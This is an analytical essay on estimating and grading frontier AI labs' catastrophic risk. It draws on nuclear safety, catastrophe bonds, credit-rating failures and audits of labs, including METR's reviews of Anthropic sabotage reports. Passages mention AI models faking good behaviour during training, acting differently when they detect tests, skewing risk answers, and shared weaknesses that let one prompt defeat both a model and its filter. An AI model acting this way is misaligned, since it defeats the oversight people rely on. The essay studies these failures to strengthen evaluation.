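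A human panel and an AI panel both made estimates for the ransomware model, which allows a direct comparison. The AI panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the human panel's estimate of how much AI increases total damage was in places more than ten times the AI panel's. If the same bias affects the other eight models, they understate the risk, perhaps badly.

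Some of the AI panel's results are hard to believe. In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the use of October 2025 AI appears to reduce the damage. The panel's stated rationale was that such tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the panel's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average when the baseline has a long upper tail. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from how the panel expressed uncertainty.

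The five simulated specialists also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. That could be genuine agreement, or it could be because all five are the same AI model with different instructions, so a rater shouldn't treat them as five independent opinions.

### What reactor engineers and storm modellers learned

The most famous attempt to estimate the risk of a disaster before it happened is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Regulators had once assumed that a reactor's containment would hold in any accident. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an essay on the study's history, explains that by 1966 experts had realised that a melting core in a large reactor could breach it. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were sufficiently unlikely, so they needed to estimate the probabilities. One adviser questioned whether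 they should dare to undertake such a study before they really knew how.

The study's engineers used event trees together with fault trees, which work backward from a failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the Commission. The group praised the method but could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Commission partly rejected the study's findings in January 1979, and two months later about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

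The accident did not prove the estimate wrong. US commercial reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one such meltdown, and at a rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing at least one by now would be about one in five. The study's findings about the causes of accidents were more useful than the estimate itself. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk. Three Mile Island began when a valve stuck open, a minor fault that operators made worse by misreading what was happening.

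Insurers face an easier version of this problem. With a catastrophe bond, an insurer borrows money from investors and keeps some or all of it if a specified disaster occurs, such as a hurricane above a certain strength. Modelling companies simulate at least 10,000 years of storms or earthquakes and count how often investors would lose money. If they would lose everything in 200 of 10,000 simulated years and nothing in the others, the expected loss is 2% a year. Agencies that rate the bonds start from these results.

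Storm modellers struggle to confirm their estimates even with more than a century of weather records, and AI modellers have no comparable records. A bond with a 2% annual chance of loss has a 67% chance of going 20 years without one. After the severe hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, the modelling company RMS raised its loss estimates for the Gulf coast, Florida and the south-east by about 40%. No major hurricane then struck the US mainland until 2017. Investors as a group have so far lost less than the models implied, but one direct hit on Miami could reverse that.

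Some of the losses came from the 2008 collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which had guaranteed the investments that held four catastrophe bonds' money. Even perfect storm simulations could have missed this. A model of AI misuse could fail in the same way, by estimating every step of an attack well but leaving out the event that causes the harm.

### Measuring overconfidence

The Lewis review's criticism applies to experts in general, who tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In one experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. More than 40% of the right answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have.

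SaferAI's panel could not be checked this way because nobody knows the true answers. As a weaker test, Murray and colleagues measured whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. A perfect match would score 1. The experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, averaging 0.38, so some stayed confident even when their guesses were far from the average. The score doesn't measure accuracy, since the whole group might be wrong.

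Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk at Delft, developed a stricter test. He mixes the real questions with others from the same field whose answers he knows and the experts don't. For each question, experts give a low, middle and high value, meant as their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If they judge their uncertainty well, 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

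Suppose each of two experts answers 20 test questions. Two of the true answers should fall outside each expert's ranges. If four do, evenly split between the two ends, the expert scores about 0.62, because bad luck could easily explain it. If ten do, the score is about 0.00014. Cooke then calculates:

weight = calibration score × information score

The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. But it varies much less than the calibration score, and an expert loses far more from a narrow range that misses the truth than they gain from its narrowness. Experts below a chosen calibration score get no weight.

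SaferAI gave its experts some calibration practice but weighted them all equally. Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers, would be a natural addition, but it often gives most of the weight to one or two people. It also assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will do well on the real ones, which is doubtful for AI catastrophes. A rater could test experts on last year's ransomware payments, but people who know those figures well may have no special insight into an engineered epidemic.

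### How well experts forecast AI progress

Experts have tended to underestimate how fast AI improves. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had reached that standard. Both groups of forecasters also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks.

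Experts also seem to have underestimated AI progress in a study closer to a rater's concerns. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several specified abilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030, but further testing suggested that a model had done it by 2025.

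The experts had said what the risk would be if AI reached a certain level, so their judgement was still usable when AI reached that level early, whereas a simple forecast for 2028 would have been out of date almost at once. SaferAI's benchmark questions have the same advantage. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also asks about catastrophes under different assumptions about AI progress.

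Conditional questions remove only the error about timing. The jump from 0.3% to 1.5% is still a judgement about what terrorists would do with a capable AI, and there has been no such epidemic to check it against. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, combined with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. Such estimates are useful to a preparedness rater because they concern the effect of precautions, some of which a lab controls.

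### What remains unsolved

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported the problems their expert workshop had left unsolved. The most basic is validation. Flood modellers can compare their predictions with actual floods, but modellers of catastrophic AI risk have no such events to use, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose. The workshop's partial remedy is to test single steps of a model. For example, some labs already run uplift studies, which compare how novices perform with and without AI. A modeller could predict the result of such a study and then check the prediction against it.

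Nobody knows how many scenarios are enough. Since any set leaves some out, the participants thought that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds on the risk. A rater can use a lower bound to conclude that a lab's risk is unacceptably high, but not that it is acceptably low.

Adding detail to a scenario doesn't always improve it. Breaking a step into smaller ones makes each easier to picture, but it adds inputs that nobody can estimate well and that may be correlated. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to 45. Most models assume that the inputs are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a risk modeller defended this assumption by arguing that experts would have to estimate the correlations too, and that poor estimates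 might do more harm than good. The agencies that rated CDOs faced the same choice and used guesses for the correlations.

Workshop participants disagreed about replacing experts with language models. Substitutes are needed because few people understand both AI and a field such as virology. But using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems is circular, and a more capable model might detect the purpose of the questions and skew its answers. Policymakers may also distrust an AI's estimate even when it is as accurate as a person's.

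### Whether to publish a number

The strongest reason to publish numerical estimates is that they can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from an attack by ten and the crime figures barely change, the modellers have to explain the discrepancy. Almost any outcome would fit a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Numbers also help critics identify exactly where they disagree, as with the gangs' success rate above, and let a regulator compare the estimated risk with a limit on acceptable risk.

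The case against these estimates is that people remember the number and forget the range. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. A lab could quote the $8.8 million at the bottom of the ransomware range and a campaigner the $1.75 billion at the top, and both would be citing the same result. Jackson and colleagues warn that detailed models built on thin evidence can create a false sense of accuracy. Much the same happened when credit rating agencies turned guesses about mortgage correlations into letter grades.

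How much disagreement between models matters depends on how their estimates are used. Two models may give very different estimates of total damage but both show that better safeguards would help more than faster incident reporting, which is enough for a lab deciding what to fix first. Certifying that a lab's risk is below a legal limit requires a credible upper bound, which no current method can provide.

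A rater should therefore publish the estimate as a range, with every input and a list of the scenarios left out, but should not convert it into the grade. Other industries don't rely on such estimates alone either. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply whatever the estimate is.

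## Testing the estimate for shared failures and model error

A risk estimate may be low because the lab is safe or because the rater made a mistake. Some mistakes make a risk look much smaller than it is, so a rater should look for them before publishing a good grade. The rater may have assumed that safeguards fail independently when one event could defeat them all, or may have ignored the chance that the risk model is wrong. The code or inputs may also contain errors.

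### When one event defeats several safeguards

Labs use several safeguards so that if one fails, another may still stop an attack. Suppose a lab trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the model's answers and monitors accounts for suspicious use, and each safeguard misses 5% of attacks. If they fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

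A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures are of this kind. Then 0.5% of attacks defeat all three together, and each safeguard independently misses another 4.5%:

chance that all three fail = 0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051

That is about 1 in 200, or 40 times the risk, even though each safeguard still misses only 5% of attacks. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, also makes the point that when two barriers are individually reliable, even a small common cause of failure can account for most of the remaining risk.

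| Share of each safeguard's failures common to all | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Four safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 400 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 340 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 140 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 1 in 39 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |

If a tenth of failures are shared, adding a fourth safeguard would barely reduce the risk. Halving the shared failures would reduce it much more, to about 1 in 380.

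Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) deals with this by limiting the reliability a reactor operator can claim. According to ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), the lowest failure rate an operator can claim for a single system is typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 demands, however many backups the system contains. An operator that needs a lower rate should add a different kind of system. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* also says that reliability claims should take account of how new the equipment is. AI safeguards are far newer than reactor valves, so a rater who adopted such a limit would have reason to set it around 1 in 1,000 or at an even higher failure rate.

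ONR tells inspectors to look for shared services, shared locations, shared working principles and shared human errors. At Fukushima in 2011, a single event disrupted all the safety systems, even where they were of different kinds or in different places. A lab's safeguards may have several things in common:

| What the safeguards share | How it could defeat several of them |
|---|---|
| Base model | A prompt that fools the model may also fool a filter built from it |
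| Staff | A team that misunderstands a threat may design every safeguard around the same mistake |
| Test set | If an attack is missing from the tests, nobody finds out that every safeguard fails against it |
| Deadline | Pressure to release a model may cut short the testing of all its safeguards |
| Administrator accounts | An intruder who takes over one account may be able to switch off several safeguards |

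Training methods can share weaknesses too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods for making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which they might fail. One condition is that a system learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Three of the cheapest methods (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one) are vulnerable to the same five conditions.

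Other pairs of methods overlap less. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers adjust a model's internal activity directly. Dung and Mai found only one clear weakness common to both, which is that a model might generalise dangerously from its safety training. A lab might gain more from combining these two than from using all three cheap methods, but Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained by debate. Their comparison is based on argument rather than experiment, and it leaves out monitoring and other controls outside training.

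Checking an AI model with many others also provides less protection than the number of checkers suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. By the formula that applies to overlapping scorecards, those ten judges count as about 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families provided about two independent votes, and a panel of 32 did little better in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026).

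Choosing the best models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. The 32-judge study improved its panel by replacing some of the six most accurate models with models ranked 15th or lower. The panels of nine and 32 models judged ordinary language questions, so the figures may differ for models that look for dangerous behaviour.

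A rater can measure how often the safeguards share a failure by running the same attacks against all of them together. In the three-safeguard example, an average of about five in 1,000 attacks would get through if a tenth of failures were shared, compared with about 0.1 if the safeguards were independent. Even two successful attacks would be strong evidence against independence, since independent safeguards would let two or more through in less than 1% of such tests. The test will miss weaknesses that the testers' attacks don't exploit, and it can't show how the safeguards will perform after a rushed release.

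Raters can also overestimate how much failures overlap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups reactor components that share features such as a manufacturer or a maintenance routine, and acknowledges that uncertainty in this kind of modelling can exaggerate common-cause failure. Two filters built from the same base model don't necessarily miss the same prompts, so raters should measure the overlap where possible rather than assume it.

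### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

A risk model gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true, and it is the only one of these quantities that a typical risk report provides. Suppose a report puts the annual risk at one in a million. The rater thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if so. The total is:

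0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

This is about eleven times the reported risk, and ten elevenths of it comes from the possibility of error.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is optimistic for most arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results.

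Errors can occur in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin badly underestimated the age of the Earth because the theory of his day did not include heating from radioactive decay. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the bomb's energy, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If a rater is 97% confident in the theory, 94% confident in the model given the theory, and 99% confident in the calculation, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 10%.

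Ord and colleagues admit that it is harder to estimate the risk if the argument fails. The rater could use the estimate they would have made without the model. A prior of 1% per lab-year barely falls after 30 lab-years without a catastrophe, so 1 in 100 is a reasonable illustrative figure.

These two numbers set a minimum for the total risk, however low the model's own estimate is. The next table assumes that the annual risk is 1 in 100 if the model is wrong.

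| Model's estimate | Total with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error | Total with a 1 in 10 chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 530 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A rater with 10% doubt about the model can't justify a grade that implies an annual risk of catastrophe below about 1 in 1,000. The lab can't earn a higher grade by refining the same model, because the limit comes from doubt about the model as a whole. Very small estimates are a warning sign for the same reason. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a physicist in the collider safety debate speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number has no practical meaning, because a mistake in the physics or the arithmetic is far more likely.

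This method makes little difference to ordinary risks, though critics object that it makes every risk look large because no argument is certain. Adding one chance in 100,000 to a 10% risk raises it only to 10.001%. The method also gives people no reason to fear dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world. Ord and colleagues point out that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. Frontier AI is different because there are specific, plausible ways it could lead to catastrophe.

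*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar complaint, that taking tiny probabilities seriously would forbid almost anything if the imagined disaster were bad enough. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer to someone who dismisses AI risk in general, but it doesn't help a rater decide how much to add to a particular lab's estimate.

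Doubt about an estimate of one in a billion raises the expected risk. The true risk could be lower than the estimate, but by at most one in a billion, and it could be higher by much more.

The objection is stronger when the aim is to compare labs. If a rater adds 1 in 1,000 to every lab's risk, labs with estimates of one in a million and one in a billion end up with almost the same total. To separate them, the rater has to judge how reliable each lab's argument is. A lab can strengthen its case with a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. For example, the physicists who assessed the LHC gave three reasons not to fear black holes. The third was that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

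If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1,000,000. That chance rises to about 1 in 10,000 if a tenth of their flaws are shared.

An argument can be flawed and still reach the right conclusion. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a US particle accelerator, put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion a year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the fact that nobody could observe its destruction. After correcting this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

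### How the CPDO got its top ratings

Errors in code and inputs are often easier to find than flaws in a theory, if someone looks for them. In 2006, Moody's and S&P both gave top ratings to a new investment called the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). Moody's model contained a coding error, and S&P accepted a false number that it could easily have checked.

The bank ABN Amro invented the CPDO in 2006. Investors bought ten-year notes that paid a high return, typically two percentage points above the rate at which banks lend to each other. To earn this return, the CPDO in effect sold insurance against defaults by companies in two credit indices, one American and one European. It could insure up to 15 times the money invested, so a 1% loss on the insured amount could cost investors 15% of their capital. Every six months it closed its contracts and opened new ones.

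The price of this insurance, known as the spread, rises when defaults seem more likely. When the spread rose, the CPDO lost money on contracts it had already sold but could charge more for new ones. It made money if spreads returned to their long-term average. After losses, it could sell more insurance, up to the limit, to win the money back. ABN Amro itself compared this to a gambler doubling the bet after losing. If the CPDO earned enough, it stopped taking risks. If its value fell below 10% of the original investment, it closed and investors lost almost everything.

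Moody's had no model for such a product, so it built one. It gave the first CPDO an Aaa rating in September 2006 and had rated notes from eleven more issuers by the end of the year. In January 2007 an investment bank's model gave different results from Moody's model. A Moody's analyst investigated and found a coding error that had raised the results for eleven of the twelve issuers by 1.5 to 3.5 steps. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2010), put the value of the affected notes at just under $1 billion.

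Moody's fixed the code in February but left the ratings unchanged. One member of the rating committee had written in an email that they would rather limit the effect on ratings than allow "a hint that the model has a bug". In April the committee voted against downgrading the notes. According to the SEC, the committee was worried about Moody's reputation, the effect on investors and the risk of proving a competitor's criticism right. Downgrades began in January 2008, and the committee attributed them to market conditions without mentioning the error.

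The *Financial Times* exposed the error that May. Moody's later dismissed three managers, including the head of the group. The SEC did not bring a fraud case because it was unsure whether it had jurisdiction over conduct in Europe. In September Moody's found another coding error, this time in the model it used to monitor CPDOs, and put €854 million of them under review, as *CPDOs under review as Moody's announces further error* reported.

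Fixing only the first bug would still have left the model's results somewhere between Aa1 and A1, which are high grades for such a risky product. S&P's case shows how much depended on the inputs. The Australian court judgment *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (Jagot, 2012) describes it in detail.

S&P would rate a CPDO AAA if it defaulted in fewer than 0.728% of simulations. Volatility, a measure of how sharply spreads move, was an important input. ABN Amro told S&P in five written messages that past volatility averaged 15%, but the average was about 28%. S&P had assumed 35% for another product linked to the same indices. Justice Jagot found that S&P could easily have calculated the average itself, but it believed the bank.

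S&P's committee rejected one of the bank's inputs, a long-term average spread of 1%, because it was about twice the historical average. The committee chose 0.4% for the first year and 0.8% for the other nine. It combined these spreads with a volatility of 15% because it believed volatility had been low. S&P used the same inputs for the first CPDO and a later Australian version called Rembrandt. It then rated a second Rembrandt without modelling it, although it had already decided to raise its volatility assumption to 25%.

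Changing any one of four inputs would have cost the CPDOs their AAA rating:

| Input | Value S&P used | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 15% | 25% | Fails AAA |
| Time at the low 0.4% average spread | One year | Two years | Fails AAA |
| Spread at the start | 0.36% | About 0.32%, the actual figure for the first Rembrandt | Fails AAA |
| Assumed gain from renewing contracts | 7% | None | Below investment grade |

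S&P knew about the two-year result when it gave the first AAA rating. In the model, the CPDO also performed better when average spreads were higher, even though higher spreads mean that defaults are more likely. This may be because the model did not link spreads to defaults, so it counted the extra income but not the extra losses.

Local Government Financial Services, an investment firm for councils in New South Wales, bought A$45 million of the second Rembrandt and sold about A$16 million of it to 13 councils that later sued. Spreads widened in the financial crisis and did not fall back. S&P cut the rating from AAA to BBB+ in February 2008, after the notes had lost more than 60% of their value. The CPDO closed that October, and the councils got back less than a tenth of their money.

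In November 2012 Jagot ruled that S&P had been negligent and misled investors, and that no reasonably competent agency could have given these notes an AAA rating. S&P, ABN Amro and the investment firm were each liable for a third of the councils' losses. *Australian Federal Court Paves the Way for Actions against Financial Product Ratings* (2012), a note by the law firm Jones Day, called it the first known decision in the common-law world that a rating agency owes potential investors a duty of care. After an appeal, the councils were free to collect their damages, according to Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*.

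### A procedure for checking a favourable grade

The experts in the Bathurst case agreed that a competent agency had to test a range of inputs, including expected conditions and exceptional but plausible ones. A rater of labs should likewise record each input's range and source, and whether anyone has checked the figure. At S&P, anyone reading such a record would have seen that a crucial number came from the bank that wanted the rating. The rater should also check that the estimate moves in the right direction. If the estimated risk falls when attackers become more skilled, the model probably has an error.

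The next step is a reverse stress test, in which the rater looks for the smallest change that would make the grade fail, then judges how plausible that change is. An ordinary stress test checks only whether the grade holds in a bad scenario the rater has chosen. The rater has to keep searching until the grade fails, because a grade can hold through moderate changes and then fall sharply. The CDO-squared tranche, for example, stayed AAA until the default probability reached 12.5%.

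Suppose a grade requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks get past the three safeguards in the earlier example. The rater increases the proportion of shared failures until the safeguards no longer meet this requirement, at slightly under 2%. The grade therefore depends on showing that almost none of the failures are shared. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3,000 varied attacks against all the safeguards together, with no successes. If the lab has only tested each safeguard separately, the rater doesn't have the evidence for the grade. The rater should also change several inputs at once, since one mistake may affect more than one of them. For example, S&P's false belief about volatility also affected its choice of spreads.

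Someone outside the rating team should then rebuild the model from its written description, without seeing the code. Moody's found its bug only because a bank had a separate model to compare with its own. S&P was likely to repeat ABN Amro's mistakes because it had adapted the bank's model. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a "red" team try to demonstrate the risk and a "blue" team try to assess it objectively, with each criticising the other's work in turn.

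An AI model could do the rebuild cheaply but might repeat the original team's errors, especially if that team also used AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At a correlation of 0.78, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. The true correlation is uncertain because the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Even so, a rebuild should include people who did not work on the original.

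Raters will sometimes have good reasons to overrule the model, such as a threat it leaves out. When they do, they should record the model's result, the final grade, the reason for the difference and who approved it. The reason must concern the lab's risk, not the rater's reputation or the lab's reaction. A reviewer can then check whether the overrides mostly go in one direction, as they did at the agency whose CDO ratings Griffin and Tang studied.

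Moody's already had a rule against letting the possible effects of a rating change influence the decision. The SEC concluded that committee members broke it because they thought nobody would find out. The record of overrides should therefore go to someone outside the committee with the power to reopen the grade.

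## Getting evidence that the lab has not selected

S&P could have caught ABN Amro's false volatility figure with market data. The mortgages behind CDOs were harder to check because the evidence was in loan files that lenders and banks held. The rating agencies did not ask for those files. SEC staff examined the three large agencies and reported in July 2008 that the agencies did not verify the loan data banks gave them and that no rule required them to.

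### The loan files nobody opened

Before buying a batch of mortgages, banks often hired a due-diligence firm to compare a sample with the lender's own guidelines. The largest of these firms, Clayton Holdings, reviewed about 911,000 loans between January 2006 and June 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 final report. Of these loans, 54% met the guidelines, and another 18% fell short but had strengths that made up for it. The remaining 28% failed, and the banks accepted 39% of those anyway.

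The loans outside the sample were a bigger problem. Suppose a bank samples 50 loans from a pool of 1,000 and the sample is typical. About 14 fail, and the bank accepts five or six of those and rejects the rest. It also buys the other 950 loans without checking them, and they contain about 266 more failures.

The Commission found that banks did not disclose these results to investors. Clayton's former president, Keith Johnson, told the Commission that he had offered the data to the rating agencies but they had not taken it up. From the data, the agencies would have learned that many loans were worse than they assumed in their models. They could not have derived a default rate from it, because a loan that breaks the guidelines may still be repaid.

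In November 2007, Fitch finally reviewed the files of 45 loans with warning signs, such as early missed payments, and found what looked like fraud or misrepresentation in almost every one. Fitch had picked suspicious loans, so the result doesn't apply to mortgages in general. Still, reviewing 45 files would have been a small job at any time in the previous three years.

### Four levels of assurance

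An assurance level describes how much an auditor verified and how much they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of frontier labs. The last column of the table gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks with one system, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about its own practices | Already |
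| 2, moderate | Months, with deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
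| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That the hardware and the cryptographic tools are sound | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assume heavy investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues say that level 3 is currently at least very difficult and level 4 is infeasible. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year.

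The levels support different conclusions. After three weeks at level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could add that the company's own test results were reproducible and that it followed its release procedure. The auditor would need level 3 to expect to notice a large training run that the company had not mentioned.

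An accurate audit of some systems can also give a wrong picture of the whole lab. A lab may run internal models with more permissions than its public product, or loosen a filter after the audit. It may protect its public service well but carelessly store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). To grade the whole lab, a rater therefore needs to know which systems the auditor left out.

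### What evaluators are allowed to see

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts to a model and read the answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and may be able to retrain the model to see what it can do.

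Even in black-box testing, testers can learn more if the lab gives them a version of the model without safeguards, which shows how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. They can also learn more from the chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI reported in November 2025 that it had given models with and without safeguards to testers of cyberattack and biological risks, and had shown the chain of thought to several other groups.

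To learn how a company behaves, an auditor needs training records, incident reports, the minutes of release decisions and interviews with staff. Even full access to the company's models cannot show this. Employees know about problems that nobody wrote down, and they can tell the auditor which documents to ask for.

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, they found that most evaluators had only black-box access. Assessments were one-off, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators test them again. Each evaluator worked under its own confidential contract, and the company could influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator published. Differences between two labs' evaluations may therefore reflect their contracts rather than their preparedness.

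Outside evaluators can have little time to test a model. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, and used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this and said it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so a rater can use the result as evidence about the model's abilities but not as evidence that Anthropic keeps its promises.

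Tests of a finished model also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some labs now write reports arguing that risk is at a particular level, and Anthropic has let METR review several of its reports. METR has seen material in these reviews that the public has not, so the reviews are the best available examples of what deeper access adds.

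The first was a trial run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would, on their own, take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, and rated it very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public version would leave out. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

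METR found more to criticise in Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) read the unredacted version and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it found weak reasoning in several places and doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to catch misbehaviour, was sensitive enough. Models may behave differently when they detect a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it might have missed more.

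METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its conclusion therefore depends partly on this short record and not only on Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. This was an updated review, which METR (2026) had expected to cover the changes Anthropic was making to its public report. A rater could then treat "very low" only as Anthropic's opinion, but shouldn't treat METR's verdict as a finding that the risk was high.

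The most recent review, by METR, covers the same subject in Anthropic's August 2026 report. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of that report but had not done so when it came out. METR's review appeared in November, when the models it covered were almost four months old. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

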